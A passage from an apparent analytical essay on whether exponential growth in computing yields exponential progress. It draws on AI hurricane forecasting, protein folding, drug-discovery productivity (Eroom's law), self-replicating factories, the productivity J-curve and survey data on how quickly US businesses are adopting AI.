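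The results have held up in use. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and DeepMind's was the most accurate computer model that season for both the path and the strength of Atlantic storms. Chalumeau and Renard (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the type of network behind DeepMind's model predicted location better than the European Centre's physics-based forecasts for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September 2026 the DeepMind model's five-day path predictions beat even the Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30%. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, DeepMind's model correctly indicated the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed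 towards southeastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

Forecasts of storm strength have improved less. In 2026 DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of strength, and a blend of several models did better than both. In *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, the atmospheric scientist Kieu (2026) blames a shortage of detailed data. Storms often strengthen over the open ocean, where there are few instruments, and satellites capture only part of a storm's structure. In September 2026 Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours.

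Sometimes a correction that takes little computing helps more than a bigger model. The European Centre's AI model predicted the paths of storms well but badly underestimated how strong they would become. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) added a simple correction to the model's output that made it competitive with the best operational forecasts of strength. The language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the whole correction in a few hours from a handful of instructions by one scientist. Computing again contributed to a better forecast, but this time by writing software, and that contribution does not show up in a plot of forecast error against the size of a weather service's computers.

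Consistency matters to the people who use these forecasts, as well as average error. An official who has to order an evacuation needs a forecast that does not swing back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped around far more than the official one. The center's forecasters accept slightly less accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

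Researchers have started to measure how much extra computing improves forecasts under the new method. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five AI models under the same conditions and found power laws in all of them. Processing ten times as much data during training cut the best model's squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes its typical error about 44% smaller. For a model of fixed size, ten times the data takes about ten times the computing. In the old weather record, a tenfold increase in computing cut the error by only 8%.

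The comparison unfairly favors the AI models, because the 44% applies to six-hour forecasts and the 8% to three-day forecasts. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) reports that extra computing reduces error much less for ten-day forecasts than for six-hour ones.

The new curve also seems to flatten. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained networks across a 1,000-fold range of computing budgets, and error fell predictably as budgets grew. Their best network within this range took about six hours to train on 32 chips and matched GraphCast, a leading model from 2023 that had needed about four weeks on 32 chips of a similar generation. They then tried budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger. Both networks improved less than the trend predicted, most likely because they had gone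 through the same historical data 6 and 14 times and had begun to learn chance patterns in it. The standard record of hourly weather starts in 1979 and grows by only about 2% a year, regardless of computing power.

That record is a product of the older method, since its makers used a physics model to fill the gaps between observations. The AI models therefore still depended on decades of large simulations, but they got far more out of them, in a jump equal to about ten years of earlier progress. Two hurricane seasons are too few to tell whether forecasts will now also improve faster from year to year.

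### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Even a moderate-sized protein has perhaps 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so a program cannot try them all. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the field's regular prediction contest and found usable figures on computing in only five cases, so a straight line through those points is weak evidence, even when it fits well.

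Their appendix includes a more informative experiment, in which the team behind Rosetta, an established prediction program, ran the same software with increasing amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase added between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the protein. (These figures are from the appendix's table. Its text gives gains ten times as large, apparently by mistake.) Across different programs, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 points.

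The difference is mostly due to better methods, above all AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. With AlphaFold 2 included, scores in the sample rose from 65 to 92 between 2015 and 2021, while computing rose about 29,000-fold. At Rosetta's best rate, that much extra computing would have added less than 4 points instead of 27. AlphaFold 2 used far more computing than its predecessors, but it could use the extra power to improve accuracy in a way that the older software could not. As in weather forecasting, the new method learned from data that people had spent decades collecting, in this case protein shapes that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

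A score of 92 leaves little room for a second jump of that size on the same scale. Any further exponential growth would have to be in another measure, such as the number of new drugs, which depends on much more than knowing a protein's shape.

### Thorstad on hardware and intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the five fields to argue against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. One reason to expect an explosion is that hardware has improved exponentially, so machine intelligence should too if the two rise in proportion. Thorstad replies that the largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

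Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, and cites Thompson and colleagues for the claim that exponential growth in computing yields at best linear growth in performance. If ability grows only with the logarithm of computing, then doubling ability means squaring the computing. Four successive levels of ability, each twice as high as the last, might take 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million units of computing. No hardware trend has sustained growth close to that for long. Thorstad invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has offered a plausible one.

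The odds of winning at chess are a candidate, since they have grown exponentially on the same data. Thorstad could fairly answer that odds of 46 to 1 against the best human do not make a program 46 times as intelligent, but a rating 665 points higher does not measure how much more intelligent it is either. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the claim that it has grown linearly is as hard to defend as the claim that it has grown exponentially.

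A better reply is that gains in ability can have large consequences even if each takes more computing than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this case against the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, but a capable system might obtain more computers. The steepest increases in difficulty also often apply only to perfect solutions. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities can be impractically slow in the worst case, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Even a small advantage in ability can have large effects, for instance when it decides a contest or builds up over time.

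This shows that diminishing returns need not prevent rapid progress, though it is no reason to expect exponential progress. Weather and protein prediction partly support the idea that progress can still be rapid. In both, a new method achieved within a few years what the old one would have needed a decade or more to do. But each was a single jump, and improvement with the new weather method already shows signs of levelling off. Sustained exponential improvement would require repeated jumps of this kind, which growth in hardware does not guarantee. Thorstad is right that one cannot infer the growth of intelligence from the growth of transistor counts.

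His argument is weaker against a forecast of the total work that machines do. Even if a single program gains little from a doubling of computing power, twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of it. The number of copies then grows exponentially along with computing power, without any copy becoming more intelligent. How much more the copies achieve together depends on how much of the job they can do and how long the rest takes.

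## The parts of a technology that cheaper computing does not speed up

Computers usually do only part of a job, so the rest of the job limits what a better computer can achieve. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall gives the example of a business that owns computer-controlled lathes. The computer halves in price every year, but the lathe, the floor space and the power cost as much as before, so the business is barely better off. Hall uses this example to support the economist Robin Hanson's argument that computers and the internet are not useful enough to other industries to pull the whole economy up to their own rate of growth.

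### Amdahl's law in a workshop

Hall compares the lathe to a program that must partly run in sequence, where Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra processors. The same law holds for any job with one part that improves and another that doesn't. Suppose the job takes one day. Let p be the share of the day that computing can speed up, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. The improved part now takes p/s of a day and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

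speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is one half and s is 10, the job takes 0.55 of a day and runs about 1.8 times as fast. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is 2.

The formula works for costs as well as time. Suppose a workshop spends $100,000 a year, 20% of it on computing, and the price of computing halves every year while everything else stays the same.

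| Year | Computing | Everything else | Total | Fall in total since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | – |
| 1 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| 2 | $5,000 | $80,000 | $85,000 | 5.6% |
| 3 | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 2.9% |
| 10 | $20 | $80,000 | $80,020 | 0.02% |

Suppose computing makes up 20% of a product's cost and its price halves every year, while the other costs stay the same. The total cost falls by 10% of its original level in the first year, then by 5%, then by 2.5%, and never by more than 20% altogether. By year 3, computing is only 3% of the total, so further price cuts hardly matter, even though computing is still getting cheaper exponentially. In the long run, the total cost falls only as fast as the cost of the slowest-improving essential part. If the other costs fell by 2% a year, for example, the total would eventually fall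 by about 2% a year too.

Hanson makes a similar point about complex devices in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor can have thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. Repeated improvements to the same part help less each time.

In the table, the owner keeps buying the same amount of computing for the same purposes. With computing so cheap, the owner might buy more of it to plan cuts that waste less metal, or to run the lathe unattended overnight. That would reduce the other $80,000. Amdahl's law gives a firm limit only for a fixed division of work, so the overall gain depends heavily on whether computers can take over some of the slow part.

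### Eroom's law

Drug research is a good test because its tools improved about as fast as computers did. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and high-throughput screening (the automated testing of large numbers of compounds) came into wide use or became many times cheaper. Over the same period, the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold. In 2012, J. W. Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell later reviewed its causes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

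A hundredfold fall in 60 years means that productivity halved about every nine years. It fell because spending per drug rose, while approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010.

Amdahl's law alone cannot explain such a fall. It predicts that better tools will eventually stop helping, but not that results per dollar will drop a hundredfold. Some other part of the work must have become much more expensive or much less effective.

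Scannell puts much of the blame on the industry's earlier successes. When a patent expires, other firms can sell the same drug, often for about a tenth of the price, and a new drug for that disease then has to beat a good, cheap one. These generic drugs rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Companies have therefore moved to diseases without good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has always been least successful. They have also given up some productive methods for good reasons, such as the way doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried out drugs on patients, which would horrify people now.

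The move to harder diseases also made laboratory tests less reliable. Before trying a drug on people, researchers test it on a model of the disease, such as an infected mouse or a dish of tumour cells. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs in the same order as tests on patients would. Models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure had high predictive validity, but companies have little further use for them because the drugs they helped to find are now cheap generics. For Alzheimer's and many advanced cancers, only poor models are available.

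Scannell argues that predictive validity matters more than the ability to test even hundreds of times as many candidates, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose laboratory scores and true effects in patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. If a company picks the highest-scoring candidate, its expected true effect is r times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations above average. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Testing a hundred times as many candidates therefore increases the chosen drug's expected advantage over the average candidate by only about 54%, and a drop in r from 0.6 to 0.4 would cancel nearly all of that gain.

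The long decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell credits genetics, which let companies identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build good models of it. But many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug can help fewer people. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, also found that productivity had stabilised. It puts the current cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion.

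### Faster discovery, slow trials

AI has since shortened the work that comes before drugs are tested on people. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose the target in the body and the molecule that acts on it, reports that 22 of its drug candidates took an average of 12 to 18 months to reach final laboratory and animal testing. The company says this usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, though Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* notes that the comparison is the company's own. AI cut the time and cost of this early work by as much as 70%, according to a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

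AI accounts for only part of these savings. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told a conference in Shanghai that getting from discovery to development usually takes about four and a half years and can now take as little as nine to twelve months. According to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), he attributed about two years of the saving to working in China, where researchers and laboratories are plentiful. AI would then account for at most 21 months of the saving.

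Trials on people take a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The early work takes four and a half years by Zhavoronkov's figure, or about 35% of the 12.8-year total. If AI cuts the early work by 70%, the whole process takes 9.7 years and runs 1.3 times as fast. If the early work took no time, the process would run 1.5 times as fast.

The overall figures show no speed-up so far. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) found that the time from start to finish had grown again, matching the longest of the past decade. Most drugs designed with the newest AI are still in trials, so these figures are weak evidence about them, but the faster early work has so far changed the total very little.

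Drugs are slow to test, and most of them fail. About 7.9% of those that enter trials win approval, so a company pays for roughly a dozen failures for each success. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, usually in a few people. Phase 2 trials test whether it works in patients, and Phase 3 trials check this in a larger group. A higher success rate in any phase would lower the cost of each approved drug, even if every trial took as long as before.

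Heffernan collects several estimates of these odds. The last column below multiplies the two success rates.

| Drugs | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| AI drugs, Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | 80–90% | about 40% | 32–36% |
| AI drugs, *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |

According to the 2024 figures, AI more than doubles a drug's chance of passing both Phase 1 and Phase 2, but according to the newer figures it makes no difference. In the newer figures, failures have only moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, by which time the company has spent more on the drug. However, 57% of the 129 drugs in the newer count are for cancer, where failure is especially common, so comparing them with the industry average is biased against AI. A third estimate, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, is that 45% of AI drugs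 advance from Phase 2, though about half of the 46 programmes it covers were still running.

The better results in Phase 1 make sense, because safety depends largely on the molecule, which software is good at designing. Whether a drug works, however, depends on whether its target drives the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the 2024 figures that AI does not yet reduce this biological risk. The Phase 1 advantage may also partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

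### The first drugs to reach the end

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. In *AI in drug discovery* (2026), Raminderpal Singh calls the result promising but says larger trials are needed. A Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should finish collecting its main results in October 2029. It will take about twice as long as the roughly 18 months Insilico needed to get from a target to a candidate drug.

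Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Takeda reports Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients, in which about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In another Phase 3 trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib reached completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for the rival pill Sotyktu (BioSpace, *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA is due to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027. The head-to-head result shows that a drug designed with heavy use of computing can beat an established competitor, though one success doesn't establish how often such drugs succeed.

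People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which no AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. A looser definition might include lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug that the FDA approved on 23 September 2026. Relay Therapeutics discovered it on a platform that combines computation with laboratory experiments.

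China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate COVID-19. Its developers took only three and a half years to go from finding the candidate to completing clinical trials. They started with a library of 49 billion compounds. Laboratory screening reduced these to just over 100, and within days an AI model cut those to nine, six of which were highly active. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* treats the result as evidence that AI-assisted development is efficient. Development was probably also faster because COVID-19 runs its course in days or weeks, so doctors can soon see whether a treatment has worked. They would have to wait longer to see this in a lung disease that worsens over years.

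### Whether computers can take over the slow steps

The main reply to Amdahl's law is that the slow part is not fixed. If computers take over more of the steps, p, the share of the work they speed up, rises and the limit rises with it. With p at 50% the limit is a twofold speed-up, at 90% tenfold and at 99% a hundredfold. This can produce dramatic gains, but exponential progress requires the untouched share to keep halving, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, because the limit doubles only when that share halves. The last few steps matter most, and they are often the hardest to hand over to computers.

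In drug trials, computing has begun by taking over paperwork. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that an AI agent that monitors trials would shorten the development of a cancer drug by about ten weeks, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). The three phases of cancer trials take an average of 10.8 years, so this would save less than 2% of the time. The agent would also save up to $5.6 million in operating costs in late-stage trials, which is useful but small compared with the hundreds of millions that the trials cost.

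Elsewhere AI has improved quality more than speed. In a randomised test on 355 patient charts, research staff decided who was eligible for cancer trials either with or without a language model. Those with the model were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the others, but took almost as long per chart (37.4 minutes compared with 37.8). A more capable agent might do the task in seconds, but patients would still have to take the drug for months before anyone could measure the result, as they did for 16 weeks in the psoriasis trials.

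Better drugs could shorten trials more than faster paperwork can. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of the effect's size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved lirafugratinib after a trial of 116 patients with no comparison group, in which 46% of patients had tumours that responded. The drug acts on a particular genetic change, and the trial enrolled only people who had it. This example is the strongest support for the reply, because the design of the molecule and the choice of patients reduced the slow work of the trial itself.

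Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones, would take computing further into physical work. High-throughput screening is an early form of this, and it spread while research productivity was falling. Robots that test more compounds on the same poor disease model are unlikely to do much better. They could help more by producing the biological data needed to build better models, since Scannell describes such data as slow and costly to gather. But if automated laboratories only speed up work before human trials, the limit of 1.5 still applies, even if their experiments finish instantly.

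The same robots might achieve more in a field without such trials. A chemist looking for a stronger glue can measure its strength at the bench, and that measurement is close to what a buyer wants to know. Automation could then cover most of the work between an idea and a useful product. Later steps, such as building a factory and persuading customers to switch, would still be slow.

A computer model that reliably predicted how a drug would act in patients would remove far more of the delay. Scannell doubts that AI can provide one soon. Pattern-finding software needs training data that resemble the problem, and for the diseases that most need new drugs, the data come from the same weak laboratory models that held back earlier research. AI might help to overcome this problem, but until it does, only tests on patients can show which predictions are right.

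### Factories that build factories

Hall expects the lathe to become cheaper. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, written shortly before the 2010s, he looks for technologies that help to produce more of themselves, which he calls autogenous. Robots that work in a robot factory are an example, because they help to make more robots. A satellite navigation device would have amazed AI researchers of the 1960s, but it does not help to build the next AI device. Once autogenous technologies can produce more of themselves without human labour, Hall expects "virtually everything" to change at the pace of Moore's law.

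Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about* calculates that a nanofactory, a machine that assembles products from individual atoms or molecules, would need to copy itself only once every year and a half to match the growth of computing. At that rate, one factory would become about a hundred in ten years. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) recounts that Hall and the researcher Robert Freitas separately estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week.

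*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a design that Hall published in 1999, in which specialised machines together make all the parts for a second set, although none can copy itself alone. Foresight Institute's *Limited expensive nanofactories* adds that two copies should build one larger and more specialised factory instead of two more copies. If each generation took half as long to build as the last, starting at one year, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. This hyperbolic growth assumes that raw materials and energy always arrive in time.

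Nobody has built a nanofactory, but a simpler machine, the RepRap 3D printer from the University of Bath, can print nearly all of its own parts. GOOD's *Building the everything machine* notes that it cannot print its computer chips and that people have to assemble it. If chips and assembly made up 10% of the printer's cost, free printing would make it at most ten times cheaper. The number of printers could also grow no faster than the supply of chips and of people to assemble them. For the growth Hall describes, the self-copying loop has to include every part and the assembly, or the supply of whatever it leaves out must grow just as fast.

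Computing has helped with the design side of nanotechnology. One proposed route starts with proteins, because cells already use them as tiny motors, pumps and cables. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for designing proteins computationally and for predicting their shapes. But turning a good design for a molecular machine into a working factory takes experiments as well as calculation.

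Even complete self-copying would differ from Moore's law, because chipmakers kept putting more computing power into each chip, whereas a factory that copies itself produces more machines of the same kind. Its products would become cheaper until they cost little more than their materials, energy and space. Hall's own objection about the lathe would then apply, because a hundred factories need about a hundred times the floor space and power of one. Further improvement would require better designs, which cheap factories would only make easier to test.

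As Hall points out, biotechnology already has the self-copying he wants. Drug companies have long grown medicines in living cells, many of which can double in about a day, hundreds of times faster than the nanofactory would need to. But the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling until about 2010, because the hard part was finding out which medicines worked.

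## How quickly industries and people take up computing

Even when a computer could do more of a job, somebody has to learn that it can, pay for it and change how the work gets done, which can take decades.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

In the simplest account, firms take up a technology after seeing other firms use it. Let s be the share of firms that use it. The rest, 1 − s, come across users at a rate proportional to s, so

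ds/dt = k·s·(1 − s),

where k measures how readily firms copy one another. The result is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. The share gains the most points per year when half the firms have adopted, then slows as non-users run out.

Under this rule the odds, s/(1 − s), grow exponentially throughout, doubling every 0.693/k years, so a new technology can be compared with one that is nearly universal. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) collected records from North Carolina cotton mills. The share of mills using electric power rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. The odds therefore rose from 1:19 to almost 5:1, doubling six and a half times in 21 years, or once every 3.2 years.

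The figures for American manufacturing as a whole rose more slowly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power went from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, so the odds doubled about every five years. The difference is partly due to what the two figures count. The first measures first use, so a mill was counted as soon as it reported electricity among its sources of power. The second measures intensive use, meaning how much a firm does with a technology once it has it, and it rose only as motors replaced steam engines.

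### What factories had to change for the electric motor

Most of the benefit of electric motors came from intensive use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before the motors arrived. One steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

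The first owners to buy large motors put them where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owner could bring in cheap power from a dam upriver, but energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of a typical factory's production costs, so even free power would have saved little.

Owners later gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the building instead of back and forth. This saved much more, because moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Buildings could also be lighter, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Managers could rearrange one department while the others kept running.

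American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, but the large gains came in the 1920s. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before then, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright say the delay was largely because it was unprofitable to replace steam-powered factories that still worked. Damron's records show other obstacles. Corporations, which could raise money more easily, electrified more often than partnerships and individual owners did. Being near a hydropower plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

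Electrification was only one cause of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. Damron found that factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, but he cites estimates that electrification accounts for only a quarter to a half of that growth. David and Wright also point to wages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly pay, after inflation, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, so owners had a new reason to reorganise.

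### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox. The economic historian Paul David (1989) replied that people could have made the same remark about electric generators in 1900. His best-known account of the parallel is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

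David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, sorted the explanations for computers' small effect on measured productivity into three groups. Statisticians might be missing part of the gain, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gain might be real but depend on a long and costly reorganisation. David favoured the third explanation and expected the reorganisation to take decades.

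Much of the paradox can be explained without assuming a delay, because computing was still too small a part of the economy for its fast growth to add much to the total. An input's direct contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. David cites figures from the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 0.9% of national income. Software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth. David did not think this settled the matter, since it could not explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed.

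*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the idea of a costly reorganisation. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes $10 million worth of goods a year, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new software. Output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten have produced a valuable new way of working, but the national accounts mostly leave it out. Later all 100 go back to production and make $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the gain because some of the new output is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. A graph of measured productivity relative to true productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

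Applying the model to American data on computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the level of productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official figure. This is a large correction, but if it had built up over thirty years, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The model also implies that weak productivity figures can be expected both from a technology that is about to raise productivity and from one that never will, which makes it hard for forecasters to distinguish the two. David warned that firms can spend years reorganising in a direction that proves unproductive.

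### Mapping something without a common unit

Historians could measure the spread of electric motors in horsepower. Computing power can also be measured, but the application of computing has no common unit. By 2000, as David noted, there were microprocessors in both cars and greeting cards, and these uses cannot sensibly be added together. Government statistics were not designed to measure the application of computing either. Apart from one survey of manufacturers, the U.S. Census Bureau had no business survey dedicated to technology use, so its researchers had to fit questions into surveys with other purposes. Economists therefore rely on four partial measures.

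| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | What buyers will pay for computing | Extra use that comes from falling prices, and free software |
| Price indices | How much cheaper a standard machine or calculation has become | Whether anyone does anything useful with it |
| User counts | How far first use has spread | How much each user does, and how well |
| Patents | Which fields inventors are working in | Whether anyone adopts the inventions, and work that nobody patents |

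Spending, the number of users, the amount of computing and patent counts can show completely different growth in the same year. When prices fall, for instance, spending and the number of users can stay flat while the amount of computing doubles. Patent counts might not change for years, or might have risen long before. Of the four, the number of users is the most direct measure of the speed of adoption.

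### A quarter of American businesses

AI use is measured more often than the use of any other application of computing. About a quarter of US businesses use AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This figure comes from a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Businesses report whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks, so one that asked a chatbot for a single slogan counts as much as one that has reorganized all its work around AI.

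Other surveys give very different answers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several from November and December 2025.

| Who answers | What counts as use | How the answers are weighted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Any AI | Each business equally | 18% |
| Individuals | Generative AI at work | Share of the labour force | 41% |
| Senior executives | Language models | By number of employees | 54% |
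| Senior executives | Any AI | By number of employees | 78% |

Large firms use AI more, so weighting the Census answers by employees raises the share. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), it rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* attributes most of the variation in estimates to who is sampled and whether the survey counts firms or people. Question wording and respondents' wish to look up to date may also matter.

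Intensive use is much rarer than first use. TechInformed reports from the Census research that 57% of firms using AI in at least one business function used it in three or fewer. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of workers at small businesses use AI, but only 6% of those users have it carry out whole workflows with little human involvement.

Benefits lag further behind. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

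This resembles the factories that put a motor where the steam engine had been. It may also mean that AI does little for many firms, and user counts don't show which explanation is right. The executives answered by early 2026, so they had mostly used weaker systems than those now on sale.

### Exponential, linear or levelling off

The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, which breaks the series into three pieces. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". On Willison's chart, between 3% and 5% of firms in each size group said yes in late 2023, and between 7% and 13% in September 2025. A broader question then raised the figure for the largest firms from about 12% to about 30% by February 2026. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

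AI adoption seemed to be levelling off in late 2025, when Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped by one percentage point to 11%. But the dip did not last. Figures collected by Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that the share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with the question unchanged. The share rose 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 in the next 24. Under the newest wording, it was 25.0% on 1 November.

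The rise has therefore been speeding up slightly, which is evidence against levelling off and weaker evidence against a straight line. Across the 24 surveys with the same question, the best-fitting straight line is typically off by 0.50 points and the best-fitting exponential by 0.44. That difference is too small to show whether growth is linear or exponential, but the two give very different forecasts. The table projects the past year's growth forward from 25% in November 2026.

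| Shape | Pace over the past year | November 2028 | November 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 points a year | 41% | 65% |
| Exponential | share doubles every 1.8 years | 54% | 171% (impossible) |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | odds double every 1.4 years | 47% | 80% |

The exponential would pass 100% in 2030, so growth can't stay exponential. An S-curve is the natural alternative, though it may level off below 100% if some businesses have no use for AI. With odds doubling every 1.4 years, first use of AI is spreading more than twice as fast as electric power spread among the North Carolina mills. This comparison favors AI, because a business today only has to open a web page to start using it, while a mill had to install motors.

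The average also combines industries that are on separate adoption curves. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Once the share of firms using AI nears its ceiling in an industry, any further exponential growth there has to come from firms doing more with AI, which the Census Bureau's headline figure does not measure.

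### Finney and Hanson on ideas and absorption

On 7 September 1998, Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney discussed what would happen if invention sped up but adoption stayed slow, during a debate about Vinge's singularity on the Extropians mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

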